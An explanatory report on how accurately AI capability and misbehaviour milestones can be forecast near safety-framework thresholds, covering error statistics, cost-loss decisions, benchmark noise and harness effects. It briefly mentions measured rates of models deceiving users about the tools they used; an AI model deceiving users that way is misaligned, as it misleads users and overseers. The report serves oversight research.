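# How accurately AI capability and risk milestones can be forecast when the result will fall close to the threshold

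## What is forecast, and when a result counts as close to the threshold

AI developers, and some of the governments that regulate them, tie decisions to thresholds. A threshold, or line, is a value fixed in advance at which a decision or classification changes. Suppose a developer has promised an extra safeguard for any model that solves at least 50% of the tasks in a test of hacking skill, and expects its next model to solve 52%. The forecast margin, the distance between the forecast and the threshold, is 2 percentage points. If the safeguard takes months to build, the developer has to act on the forecast rather than wait for the result. How far it can rely on the 52% depends on how much forecasts of this sort usually miss by, and on which question the developer is using the forecast to answer.

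xAI, which makes the Grok models, has set a threshold like this one. Under its *Risk Management Framework* (2025), the company would deploy a system only if its dishonesty rate on MASK, an honesty benchmark, stayed below 50%. The LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes this criterion and objects that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". If that is right, a forecaster could predict the score perfectly and still learn little about that risk.

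### Three kinds of line

xAI's criterion is a line on a benchmark, that is, on a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Researchers set many such lines purely to have something to forecast. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, asked when AI agents would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of 500 problems from real software projects, and they call that figure an arbitrary marker of strong performance. For RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems, they chose a score of 1, the level of human experts. When a model passes either mark, a forecasting question settles and nobody has to do anything.

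A rate of misbehaviour in use is the share of a model's replies to real users that contain something its developer does not want, such as deception about the tools it used. These rates are often a few cases per 100,000 replies. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They also hypothesised beforehand that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or more, so reaching that threshold would have refuted the hypothesis. They write that their estimates can inform a decision to release a model, which is weaker than a rule that blocks release. For the categories they already knew, the natural threshold is the previous model's rate, because a developer first wants to know whether the new model will behave worse than the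 old one.

Named capability levels are thresholds defined in words. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. Both levels concern severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model can reach High in cybersecurity by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it deploys a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and it must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the standard.

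OpenAI attaches numerical "indicative thresholds" to its automated tests. These are scores it chose in advance as signs that a model may have reached a level. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, reads the results, may ask for deeper study, and makes a recommendation based on both the scores and "holistic judgment". The company's leadership makes the final decision. A score of 52% against an indicative threshold of 50% would therefore be evidence that the model had reached the level, but would not settle the matter. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) later described a similar approach, which commits the company to a "margin of security" and an overall judgment of the evidence.

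A named level such as "High" is awkward to forecast. No scale measures how far a model is from the level, and forecasters have only its scores on the underlying tests. The people who set the level also decide whether a model has reached it, and they can redefine it. Such levels are still common. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, covers the policies of twelve developers, and the first component it describes is capability thresholds.

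### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

High and Critical concern what a model can do, while a risk threshold limits how likely and how severe the resulting harm may be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example from American aviation, where failures that prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Two models with the same capability can pose different risks, depending on how many malicious people have access, how skilled those people are, and how well society has prepared.

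Koessler and colleagues recommend that developers start with a risk threshold, trace the paths from capabilities to harm, and work out the capability level at which estimated risk would exceed that threshold. This level becomes the capability threshold, which they say should be the main basis for developers' decisions because risk estimates are still too unreliable. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives three reasons for this unreliability: AI lacks aviation's long record of accidents, its failures may be of a new type, and its interactions with society are hard to model.

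A third option is a threshold on computing power. The European Union's AI Act classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk. Computing power is the easiest of the three to forecast, and developers can do so early, but Koessler and colleagues consider it a very imperfect proxy for risk, worse than capability. Nobody could check a forecast that a model will raise the yearly chance of some catastrophe by one in a million, because the change in risk can't be observed. The forecasts that people can check concern capabilities and misbehaviour rates.

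OpenAI's 2023 framework used the terms "risk levels" and "risk thresholds", which forecasters then adopted. The terms cause some confusion because, as Koessler and colleagues point out, OpenAI defined these thresholds by what models can do, which makes them capability thresholds.

### Four questions about one result

Calling a forecast accurate means little without saying which of the four questions it was meant to answer. Suppose the developer that expects 52% scored 45% with its last model and scores 49% with the new one. Its forecast of the value was off by 3 points, and it was wrong about the side of the threshold but right about the direction of change. The date of crossing now depends on a later model. If the new model had scored 75%, the forecast of the value would have been off by 23 points, but the forecast of the side would have been correct.

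The value being forecast depends on the test conditions the forecaster assumes. Pimpale and colleagues predicted that the best models would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified in January 2026 with little elicitation (the effort put into tools, prompts and computing time to bring out a model's best performance) and 87% with a lot of it. If the threshold were 70%, the first forecast would fall below it and the second above it.

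Forecasting the direction of a change means forecasting which side of a threshold the result will fall on, with the last model's value as the threshold. Williams and colleagues assess direction separately from the rate, and they split their results at a change of 1.5 times because direction is harder to predict when the rate has hardly changed.

When a forecast gives the date a score will reach a threshold, an error in the score shifts that date, and the shift is much larger if scores are rising slowly. With high elicitation, Pimpale and colleagues expected 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, about two months after the date for which they forecast 87%. At that rate, an error of 3 points shifts the date by about two months. Their 95% interval for reaching 90% ran from October 2025 to September 2027. For the expert level on RE-Bench, their best guess was December 2026, with an interval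 from August 2025 to May 2033. Developers may have to make such forecasts as well. METR's (2025) template for safety frameworks, which draws mainly on the European Union's code of practice, includes a heading for "Estimated timelines to higher tiers".

### Point forecasts, probabilities and the no-change baseline

A point forecast is a single predicted value, and a probability forecast is a stated chance that an event will happen. They are easy to confuse when both are written as percentages. The 52% above is a predicted share of tasks, so it doesn't show how likely the developer thinks a score over 50% is.

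*How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, analyses a survey of 421 people who made both kinds of forecast. They predicted the best score on each of five benchmarks at the end of 2025, and estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating in each of four areas during the year. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high, and OpenAI did raise it. A single outcome cannot show that 30% was a bad forecast, so forecasters use scoring rules that work over many questions.

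A forecast also needs a baseline for comparison. The usual choice is the no-change baseline, the forecast that the next value will equal the last observed one. It is inaccurate when scores rise quickly. For example, the best score on OSWorld, a set of simple computer-use tasks, was 24.5% at the time of the survey and 72.6% at the end of the year. The no-change baseline was off by 48 points, while the median forecast of 60% was off by 13.

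On SWE-bench Verified, the forecasters' advantage over the baseline depends on which score counts as "last observed". OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was still open, as *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) notes, and the best known score rose from 55.0% to 71.7%. The best score at the end of the year was 80.9%, so the median forecast of 88% missed by 7 points. The baseline misses by 26 points if it uses the older score and by 9 if it uses the newer one, so the forecasters' advantage is either 19 points or 2.

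What Williams and colleagues call the previous-rate baseline assumes that a rate will stay the same from one model to the next. It is most likely to be accurate for misbehaviour rates, since many of them change little between models. In 9 of their 20 categories, the rate changed by a factor of less than 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Because the baseline assumes no change, it can't predict which direction a rate will move or when it will cross a threshold.

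### How close is close

A fixed margin, such as 5 points from the threshold, is a poor definition of a "close" forecast because forecast errors and scoring scales vary between benchmarks. In the survey, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40% and the outcome was 40.7%. For Cybench, a set of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions, the median forecast was 62% and the outcome was 82%. A 5-point margin is about seven times the forecast error in the first case and a quarter of it in the second. On RE-Bench, where a score of 1 is the expert level, "5 points" has no obvious meaning.

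A forecast or measured value is therefore near-threshold here if its margin is no larger than the typical forecast error for that quantity. The error over many forecasts is a better guide to this than a single miss of 0.7 points, which may be luck. Pimpale and colleagues measured it in a backtest, fitting six methods to earlier data and judging them on later data that already existed. Across six benchmarks, the root mean square error (RMSE, the square root of the average squared forecast error) ranged from 8.2 points for the best method to 19.7 for the worst. If those errors carried over to the hacking test, a forecast of 52% against a threshold of 50% would be near-threshold with any of the six methods. With the best method, any forecast between about 42% and 58% would be near-threshold.

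Those figures come from short test windows, some of only two months, and forecasts made a year ahead will probably be less accurate. So the same 52% result can count as close to the threshold for a forecast made in January but not for one made in November, when the forecaster knows more.

Errors in forecasts of misbehaviour rates should be measured as ratios rather than differences, because a rise from 2 to 4 cases per 100,000 replies is only 0.002 percentage points but doubles the rate. The multiplicative error is the larger of the forecast and actual rates divided by the smaller, so a forecast that is double the actual rate and one that is half of it both have an error of 2. Williams and colleagues report an average multiplicative error of 1.75 for forecasts from recent user conversations. If that is the typical error and the threshold is 10 cases per 100,000, every forecast between about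 5.7 and 17.5 cases per 100,000 counts as close to the threshold.

### Before the model exists, and after

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, the survey's respondents forecast scores for the end of 2025. Most of the models that would settle the questions did not exist yet, so respondents had to guess what developers would build, how well it would work, and whether anyone would publish a score. Pimpale and colleagues were in the same position when they extrapolated from the release dates of earlier models.

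Williams and colleagues tested a finished model. They took past conversations between users and its predecessor, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour. Their forecast could still be wrong if people used the model differently after release or if the test set-up differed from the live service, but they did not have to guess the model's abilities. OpenAI was also assessing an existing model when *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Error rates for forecasts about existing models should not be applied to forecasts about models that have yet to be built, or the reverse.

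Both sorts of forecast can set off action. Under its framework, OpenAI starts work on safeguards once a system "appears likely to cross" a threshold, before any formal finding, and it calls for extreme caution with models that it forecasts will reach Critical. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, advise planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than as point estimates to optimise around, and they warn that the field has few forecasts with known outcomes to learn from. They are writing about the arrival of AI that can do most economically valuable work, and a government can prepare for that across a range of dates. A developer with a trigger at 50% has less room, because someone must eventually decide whether the model is above or below it.

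Evidence on how accurately people forecast these results comes from surveys, tournaments, backtests of methods that predict benchmark scores, pre-release predictions of misbehaviour rates, and developers' decisions about capability levels. To judge this evidence, we need statistics for small margins, a sense of how precisely the outcome can be measured, and a way to score the forecasts.

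## What statistics says about forecasts with small margins

The developer in the earlier example expects its next model to score 52% on the hacking test, where a score of 50% triggers an extra safeguard. The model will cross the threshold unless its score is more than 2 points below the forecast. If the developer knows how often forecasts like this one are more than 2 points too high, it can work out the chance of crossing.

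### From a margin to a probability

The calculation needs two assumptions about forecast errors. They average zero, so the forecasts are unbiased, and they follow a normal distribution, the bell curve in which small errors are common and large ones rare. The RMSE is then the same as the standard deviation, the usual measure of a bell curve's width. The chance of crossing is

P = Φ(margin / error)

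where the margin is the forecast minus the threshold and the error is the RMSE of comparable forecasts. Φ, the Greek letter phi, stands for the share of a bell curve that lies to the left of a given point, counted in standard deviations from the centre. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is about 84% and Φ(−1) is about 16%. The formula follows from the curve's symmetry: the model crosses if the error is no worse than minus the margin, and the share of the curve to the right of −2 points equals the share to the left of +2.

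Under these assumptions, a forecast within one typical error of the threshold implies a chance of crossing between 16% and 84%, the values of Φ(−1) and Φ(1).

For benchmark scores, a reasonable figure for the forecast error is 9.5 points, the RMSE that Pimpale and colleagues measured when they backtested the method used for their published forecasts. The developer's margin of 2 points is 0.21 of that error, which gives a 58% chance, Φ(0.21), that the score will fall on the predicted side of the threshold. A forecast of 52% is therefore only slightly better than a coin toss at predicting the side. Margins of 5, 10 and 20 points raise the chance to about 70%, 85% and 98%.

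The 9.5-point error already includes noise in the outcome, because Pimpale and colleagues compared predicted scores with measured ones. A forecaster who adds a separate allowance for test noise counts it twice. Adding 5 points of test noise, for example, would raise the error to 10.7 points (the square root of 9.5² + 5²) and wrongly cut the chance at a 10-point margin from 85% to 82%. If the new test is noisier than those in the backtest, the forecaster needs to add only the excess.

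### How well the bell curve fits

American football has a long record of point forecasts that can be used to check the assumption. Bookmakers publish a "point spread", the number of points by which they expect the favourite to win. Stern (1991), in *On the Probability of Winning a Football Game*, compared spreads with results over three professional seasons and found that the errors roughly followed a bell curve, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation just under 14 points. Sides, Harvill and Sides (2022), in *Converting College Football Point Spread Differentials to Probability*, apply the formula to a college game in which a rating system expected Baylor to win by 2.9 points and the bookmakers' spread was 2.5. If the errors have a standard deviation of 15 points, the 0.4-point difference gives Baylor a 51% chance of winning by more than the spread.

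Football scores also show where the bell curve goes wrong. Most scores come in threes and sevens, so 9.6% of college games end with a difference of exactly three points, while a fitted bell curve predicts 3.6%. Benchmarks with few tasks have a similar problem. On a test of 40 tasks, scores move in steps of 2.5 points, and a model can land exactly on 50%. The wording of the developer's promise therefore matters more here than a point or two in the forecast. With a forecast of 52%, the chance of crossing the threshold is about 63% if the promise covers models that solve "at least" half the tasks, and about 53% if it covers those that solve "more than" half.

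The bell curve also extends past the ends of the scale. With a forecast of 95% and an error of 9.5 points, it puts 30% of outcomes above the maximum of 100%. The formula is therefore most reliable for thresholds in the middle of the range. For misbehaviour rates, where errors are ratios, the same calculation works on the logarithms of the rates.

Economic forecasters have tested the assumption too. *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors* (2017) explains how the US Federal Reserve turns 20 years of past errors into uncertainty bands, one RMSE either side of the forecast. If the errors followed a bell curve, 68% of outcomes would fall inside the bands. The actual share ranged from 55% to 85%, depending on the variable and how far ahead the forecast was made. Most of these gaps could be chance, although according to the paper its tests are weak because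 the errors are few and correlated. Pimpale and colleagues had far less data for their figure of 9.5 points, which is based on the few models in their dataset that were at the frontier when released.

### When forecasts lean one way

If forecasts run 5 points too high on average, the developer's 52% should be corrected to 47%, which is 3 points below the threshold instead of 2 points above it. The table shows the effect of a 5-point bias in each direction, with the error around the corrected forecast still at 9.5 points.

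| Forecast minus threshold | Chance of crossing, no bias | Forecasts 5 points too high | Forecasts 5 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 58% | 38% | 77% |
| 5 points | 70% | 50% | 85% |
| 10 points | 85% | 70% | 94% |
| 20 points | 98% | 94% | over 99% |

Bias matters most near the threshold because the bell curve is tallest in the middle. Each point of bias changes the chance of crossing by about 4 percentage points when the forecast is close to the threshold, but by about half a percentage point when the margin is 20 points. A bias larger than the margin can also change which side of the threshold is more likely.

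Misjudging the size of the forecast error matters much less at small margins. At a 2-point margin, the chance of crossing the threshold only falls from 60% to 54% as the RMSE rises from 8.2 to 19.7 points, the best and worst values in the backtest. At a 10-point margin, it falls from 89% to 69%. So a forecaster working close to a threshold has more to gain from finding out whether past forecasts tended to be too high or too low than from estimating their RMSE precisely.

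The table applies to a bias that appeared after the backtest, for instance because developers changed how they train models. The RMSE already includes any bias that was present during the backtest. If a 5-point bias was present then, the remaining spread is 8.1 points, because the squares of the bias and the spread add up to the square of the 9.5-point RMSE. The two biased figures for a 2-point margin then become 36% and 81%.

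Forecasts can stay biased for decades. According to the Federal Reserve study, forecasters have overpredicted American short-term interest rates since the mid-1980s. Between 1996 and 2015, their forecasts for about three years ahead were 1.8 percentage points too high on average. The study still recommends treating new forecasts as unbiased, on the grounds that forecasters learn from their mistakes.

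For AI benchmarks, it is hard to know even the direction of a forecast's bias. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because their method ignored the gains from letting models compute for longer on each problem. Raising their 87% forecast for SWE-bench Verified to allow for this would have moved it further from the year-end best of 80.9%. One result can't show that the method's forecasts tend to be too high, but it does show that correcting for an unmeasured bias can make a forecast worse.

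### When a 58% chance is enough to act on

Meteorologists have long had to decide what to do with forecasts that are only slightly better than a coin toss. Their standard tool is the cost-loss model, which Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces to work by Ångström in 1922. Protective action costs C whether or not the bad event happens. If the event happens without protection, the loss is L. If the event has probability P, doing nothing costs P × L on average, so acting is cheaper on average when P is greater than C/L. Carter's *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies* (1972) credits this rule to Thompson and Brier (1955) and adds that either choice will do if P equals C/L.

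Suppose the developer can build its safeguard in advance for $1 million, and a model that crosses the threshold without one would cost $10 million in delays and emergency work. The ratio of cost to loss (C/L) is therefore 0.1. With a 58% chance of crossing, doing nothing costs $5.8 million on average, so the developer should build the safeguard. It should do so even if it expects a score of only 38%, because a forecast 12 points below the threshold still leaves a 10% chance of crossing. A 5-point bias in the 52% forecast would not change the decision.

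If the safeguard costs $5.5 million instead, C/L is 0.55, and the forecast that settled the decision at a ratio of 0.1 is almost no help. The developer should still build the safeguard, but doing so saves only $0.3 million on average, and with a forecast of 51% it should not build. If its forecasts run 5 points too high, the real chance of crossing is 38% and building wastes $1.7 million on average.

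In the weather literature, the ratio of the cost of protection to the loss it prevents tends to be low. Richardson lists 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for protecting orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for deciding how much fuel an aircraft should carry and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. All are below 0.16, the lowest chance of crossing the threshold that a near-threshold forecast can have under the formula. A developer with ratios like these should act on every near-threshold forecast, whether it falls above or below the threshold. AI safeguards may well be more expensive relative to the losses they prevent, particularly if building them delays a product.

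A forecast that clearly favors one decision adds nothing if the user would have made that decision without it. Richardson therefore measures a forecast's value against how well a user could do knowing only how often the event happens. If half of all comparable models cross the line, a developer with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1 would build the safeguard every time, even without a forecast. A forecast helps this developer only when it puts the chance below 10%, so that the developer can skip the safeguard.

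A forecast's usefulness also depends heavily on whether the developer receives a probability or just "above" or "below". A forecast of 48% becomes "below the line", which sounds like a reason to do nothing, even though the chance of crossing is 42%. Richardson found that a yes-or-no forecast of rain five days ahead was worthless to users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6, and that probability forecasts helped a much wider range. AI weather models show the same gap. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), a single-value forecast for the next day was useful at ratios from about 0.06 to 0.56, while an ensemble, a set of forecasts that gives users probabilities, was useful from 0.01 to 0.89. Nelson and Winter (1960), in *Weather Information and Economic Decisions*, had already concluded that better communication could make forecasts more valuable without any gain in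 skill. An AI forecaster can easily improve communication by publishing the typical error next to the point forecast.

The cost-loss model has limits that matter more for AI than for raisin growing. It minimises average expense over many decisions, so it suits someone who can absorb a bad run. Carter describes a more cautious strategy for operators with little capital, who protect themselves more often than the long-run optimum because a few losses in a row could ruin them. A developer facing a rare and very large harm is in a similar position. The model also assumes that one party pays both C and L. A developer pays for its own safeguards, but the public may bear most of the harm if those safeguards are missing. If a safeguard costs $1 million and its absence would cost the developer $2 million and society as a whole $20 million, the ratio is 0.5 for the developer and 0.05 for society. At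 a 42% chance of crossing, the developer saves money on average by waiting, but society would be better off if the developer added the safeguard.

### Whether a near miss matters

Predicting the wrong side of a threshold may seem a minor error when the margin is small. A model that scores 49% has almost the same capability as one that scores 51%. If the threshold is 50%, a forecaster who predicts 51% when the model scores 49% is off by only 2 points.

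The argument is sound when harm rises smoothly with the measured quantity. If each extra point on the hacking test adds about the same amount of expected damage, a rise from 49% to 51% adds very little, and no more than a rise from 69% to 71%. The threshold is then just a convenient mark on the scale, like the arbitrary thresholds in many forecasting questions.

A risk that rises smoothly with capability can still rise steeply, though. If an attack has ten steps, all of which must succeed, a model that completes each step 90% of the time will complete the whole attack 35% of the time. If its success rate per step rises to 92%, it will complete 43% of attacks. A test of single steps would show a gain of 2 points, while a test of whole attacks would show a gain of nearly 9. We therefore need to know how the score relates to the harm before we can call two models almost the same.

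The argument fails outright where people attach a large consequence to the line. A model just over the computing threshold in the European Union's AI Act is hardly more dangerous than one just under it, but its developer faces stricter legal requirements, as Koessler and colleagues note. A company that has promised to hold back any model above 50% faces a similar jump in consequences if its rivals can release theirs in the meantime. For the developer, L can be $10 million at 50% and nothing at 49%, even though the risk to the public has barely changed. Forecasting which side of the line the result will fall on is then worth real effort, because people's obligations depend on it.

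When a lot depends on a result, people can also act to change it. Sides and colleagues note that football teams make decisions late in a game to get ahead of, or stay within, certain "key numbers", which is one reason the bell curve fits badly near those numbers. Koessler and colleagues worry that risk thresholds would give companies an incentive to produce artificially low risk estimates. A developer with the same incentive on a capability test could put less effort into elicitation once the score approached 50%. If developers did this, results would cluster just below the threshold, and the forecast error measured on benchmarks with nothing at stake would be a poor guide to the error on such tests.

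### Acting at a lower line

Developers can allow for forecast error by acting when the forecast reaches a set level below the threshold, which leaves a safety buffer. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for developers whose models are not yet among the most capable, has "pre-hazard thresholds" as well as thresholds for hazardous capabilities. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of companies' policies, describes early-warning tests with preset alert thresholds that trigger a response plan when a model reaches them.

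The crossing formula gives the size of the buffer. Suppose the developer wants any forecast it ignores to have less than a 5% chance of crossing. On a bell curve, 5% of outcomes lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the centre. With a standard deviation of 9.5 points, that distance is 15.6 points, so the developer needs a buffer of about 16 points and should start work on its safeguard whenever it forecasts a score of 34% or more. If its forecasts run 5 points too low, it needs a buffer of about 21 points. With the least accurate method in the backtest, it would need 32 points and should start work at a forecast of 18%.

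Choosing a buffer amounts to choosing a cost-loss ratio. A developer that acts whenever the chance of a crossing exceeds 5% behaves as if that ratio were 0.05, so it treats a missed crossing as 20 times as bad as an unnecessary safeguard. A ratio of 0.1 implies a buffer of about 12 points, and a ratio of 0.01 implies about 22. If the developer stated its ratio, outsiders could argue about its values separately from its statistics.

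Building safeguards when the forecast is below the threshold causes many false alarms. When the forecast is 35%, the developer builds its safeguard even though the model has a 94% chance of staying below the threshold, and at 42% the chance is still 80%. Engineers make the same trade-off when they decide whether a manufactured part meets its specification. A guide from the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2012) describes acceptance limits that balance the "consumer's risk" of passing a bad item against the "producer's risk" of rejecting a good one.

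The guide also distinguishes the risk for a single item from the average risk over many. The 16-point buffer limits the risk for each forecast. A forecast just under 34% has nearly a 5% chance of a missed crossing, and a forecast of 20% has less than a 0.1% chance, so the average over all the forecasts that the developer ignores will be well below 5%. A developer that accepts a 5% average could use a smaller buffer, but the risk would then be higher for the models whose forecasts are closest to the lower line.

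## How precisely the outcome itself can be measured

Suppose the developer's new model solves 49% of the tasks in the hacking test, just under the 50% threshold. It might have solved 51% on another set of equally hard tasks, or on a second attempt at the same ones. In that case, the forecast of 52% was on the wrong side of the threshold only because of the tasks and attempt the developer happened to use.

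### Noise from the choice of tasks

The usual measure of this noise is the standard error: the typical distance between a score and the share of tasks the model would solve if it could attempt an unlimited number of similar ones. When each task counts as either solved or failed, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share solved and n is the number of tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out how to apply such statistics to tests of language models, with advice on running and reporting them so that noise misleads fewer people.

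The standard error is 1.8 points for a score of 80% on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and 6.1 points for a score of 82% on the 40 tasks in Cybench. A model's underlying success rate usually lies within two standard errors of its score, so a model that scores 82% on Cybench could have an underlying rate anywhere from about 70% to 94%.

Even so, noise of this size can't explain the larger misses in the survey of 2025 forecasts. The 20-point miss on Cybench is more than three standard errors, and the 7-point miss on SWE-bench Verified is about four. The 0.7-point miss on FrontierMath is smaller than the noise. A test would need about 4,900 problems to have a standard error that small, and FrontierMath has a few hundred.

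The standard error is largest at 50%, which is the developer's threshold. At that score, it is 7.9 percentage points for a test of 40 tasks and 2.2 for a test of 500. If a model scored 52%, the developer would need a test of about 1,700 tasks to be 95% confident that the model would solve more than half of all such tasks.

On small tests, the formula can also understate the noise. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) cites a warning about this and adds that many benchmarks for AI agents report a single run with no interval. In the extreme case, a model solves all 40 tasks and the formula gives a standard error of zero, yet a model with an underlying success rate of 93% would get a perfect score about 5% of the time.

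How much the choice of tasks matters depends on what the threshold is for. A developer worried about hacking wants to know how the model would perform against targets outside the test, so the full standard error applies. A forecasting question about SWE-bench Verified resolves based on the score for the benchmark's 500 problems, so only luck in individual attempts can change the result.

### Related tasks, repeated runs and paired comparisons

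The formula is valid only if tasks are independent, and often they aren't. MGSM, one of three tests in an example from Miller, has the same school maths problems in several languages. A model that gets a problem wrong in French will probably get it wrong in German too.

Statisticians correct for such clusters by multiplying the standard error by √(1 + (m − 1)r), where m is the number of tasks in each cluster and r is the correlation between results within a cluster. If the hacking test's 40 tasks form ten clusters of four with a correlation of 0.5, the standard error at a score of 50% rises from 7.9 to 12.5 points, the same as for a test of 16 independent tasks.

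Running the test several times makes the result somewhat more precise, but it removes only the luck of individual attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on each of the mixed tasks, luck would account for a third of the variance (the square of the standard error) and differences between tasks for the rest. Even unlimited repeats would then lower the standard error on a 500-task test only from 2.2 to 1.8 percentage points.

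When the list of tasks is fixed, the only noise left is chance variation between runs, but it can be large. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) examines 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified by three models, each in two harnesses (the software that presents tasks, supplies tools and manages context). Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run chosen. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at a temperature of zero, which is meant to make a model's output as repeatable as possible. The paper concludes that a reported improvement of 2 or 3 points may be noise, and it recommends several independent runs per task.

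A developer can also exploit this noise. If a model averages 89% over many runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, it has about a 25% chance of reaching a 90% threshold in a single run. If the developer runs the test five times and publishes the best score, the chance rises to about 77%. When a forecasting question is about the best score by any model, the result is also biased upwards, even if nobody intends it, because the highest of many noisy scores is often a lucky one.

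When the threshold is the previous model's score, evaluators can reduce the noise by comparing the two models task by task. Suppose the new model solves 400 of 500 tasks and the old one solved 385, a gap of 3 percentage points. If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of the gap is 2.6 points. But suppose the models had the same result on 445 tasks, while the new model alone solved 35 and the old one alone solved 20. The gap comes entirely from those 55 tasks, and comparing the models task by task lowers its standard error to 1.5 points, which makes the 3-point gap fairly good evidence of an improvement.

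When METR moved its tests to new software, the overall results for five models had widely overlapping intervals in the old and new systems. A paired comparison, which used scores on the same tasks, showed that two of the five, GPT-4o and o3, had done significantly better in the old system (METR, 2026). Pairing can't help when a result is compared with a fixed threshold such as 50%, because there is no second set of results.

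### One model, two harnesses

Sampling noise on a large test is a few points, but changing the harness can shift a score much more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out, and it scores models on how efficiently they act compared with people.

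The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI built for its models. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it acts.

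| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

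A forecasting question on whether Astra would pass 80% would have resolved no in the Standard harness and yes in the Provider Adapter. Scores vary with reasoning effort by 45 points in the Standard harness but by only 3 in the Provider Adapter. A spending limit could have settled the question by accident, since a cap of $25,000 per run would have excluded every Standard run and no Provider Adapter runs.

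OpenAI had drawn attention to the problem two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which explains that the official harness discarded its model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. With both settings changed, the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later showed a gap in the same direction.

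Mixing harnesses also distorts comparisons between models. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the most widely shared comparison at Astra's launch set its 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although only the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. On the same harness, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, still a very large improvement.

ARC Prize now publishes and labels both results, one to compare models on a common basis and the other to measure what each model can do with its developer's own tools. A developer deciding whether a model needs a safeguard should usually go by the higher score, because people who want to misuse the model can also choose their harness.

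### How METR fits a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR infers it from a fitted curve rather than measuring it directly, so the result depends on the fitting method as well as the tasks.

METR starts with 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them it pays skilled people to do the task and takes an average of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. The model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve for the chance of success:

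chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon (the value of t at which its chance of success is 50%), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely, giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. The same curve gives the 80% horizon, which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1 and about a tenth if β is 0.6.

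METR calculates its 95% interval by repeatedly drawing random samples from its data (first task families, then tasks, then attempts) and refitting the curve to each sample. The interval covers the middle 95% of the results.

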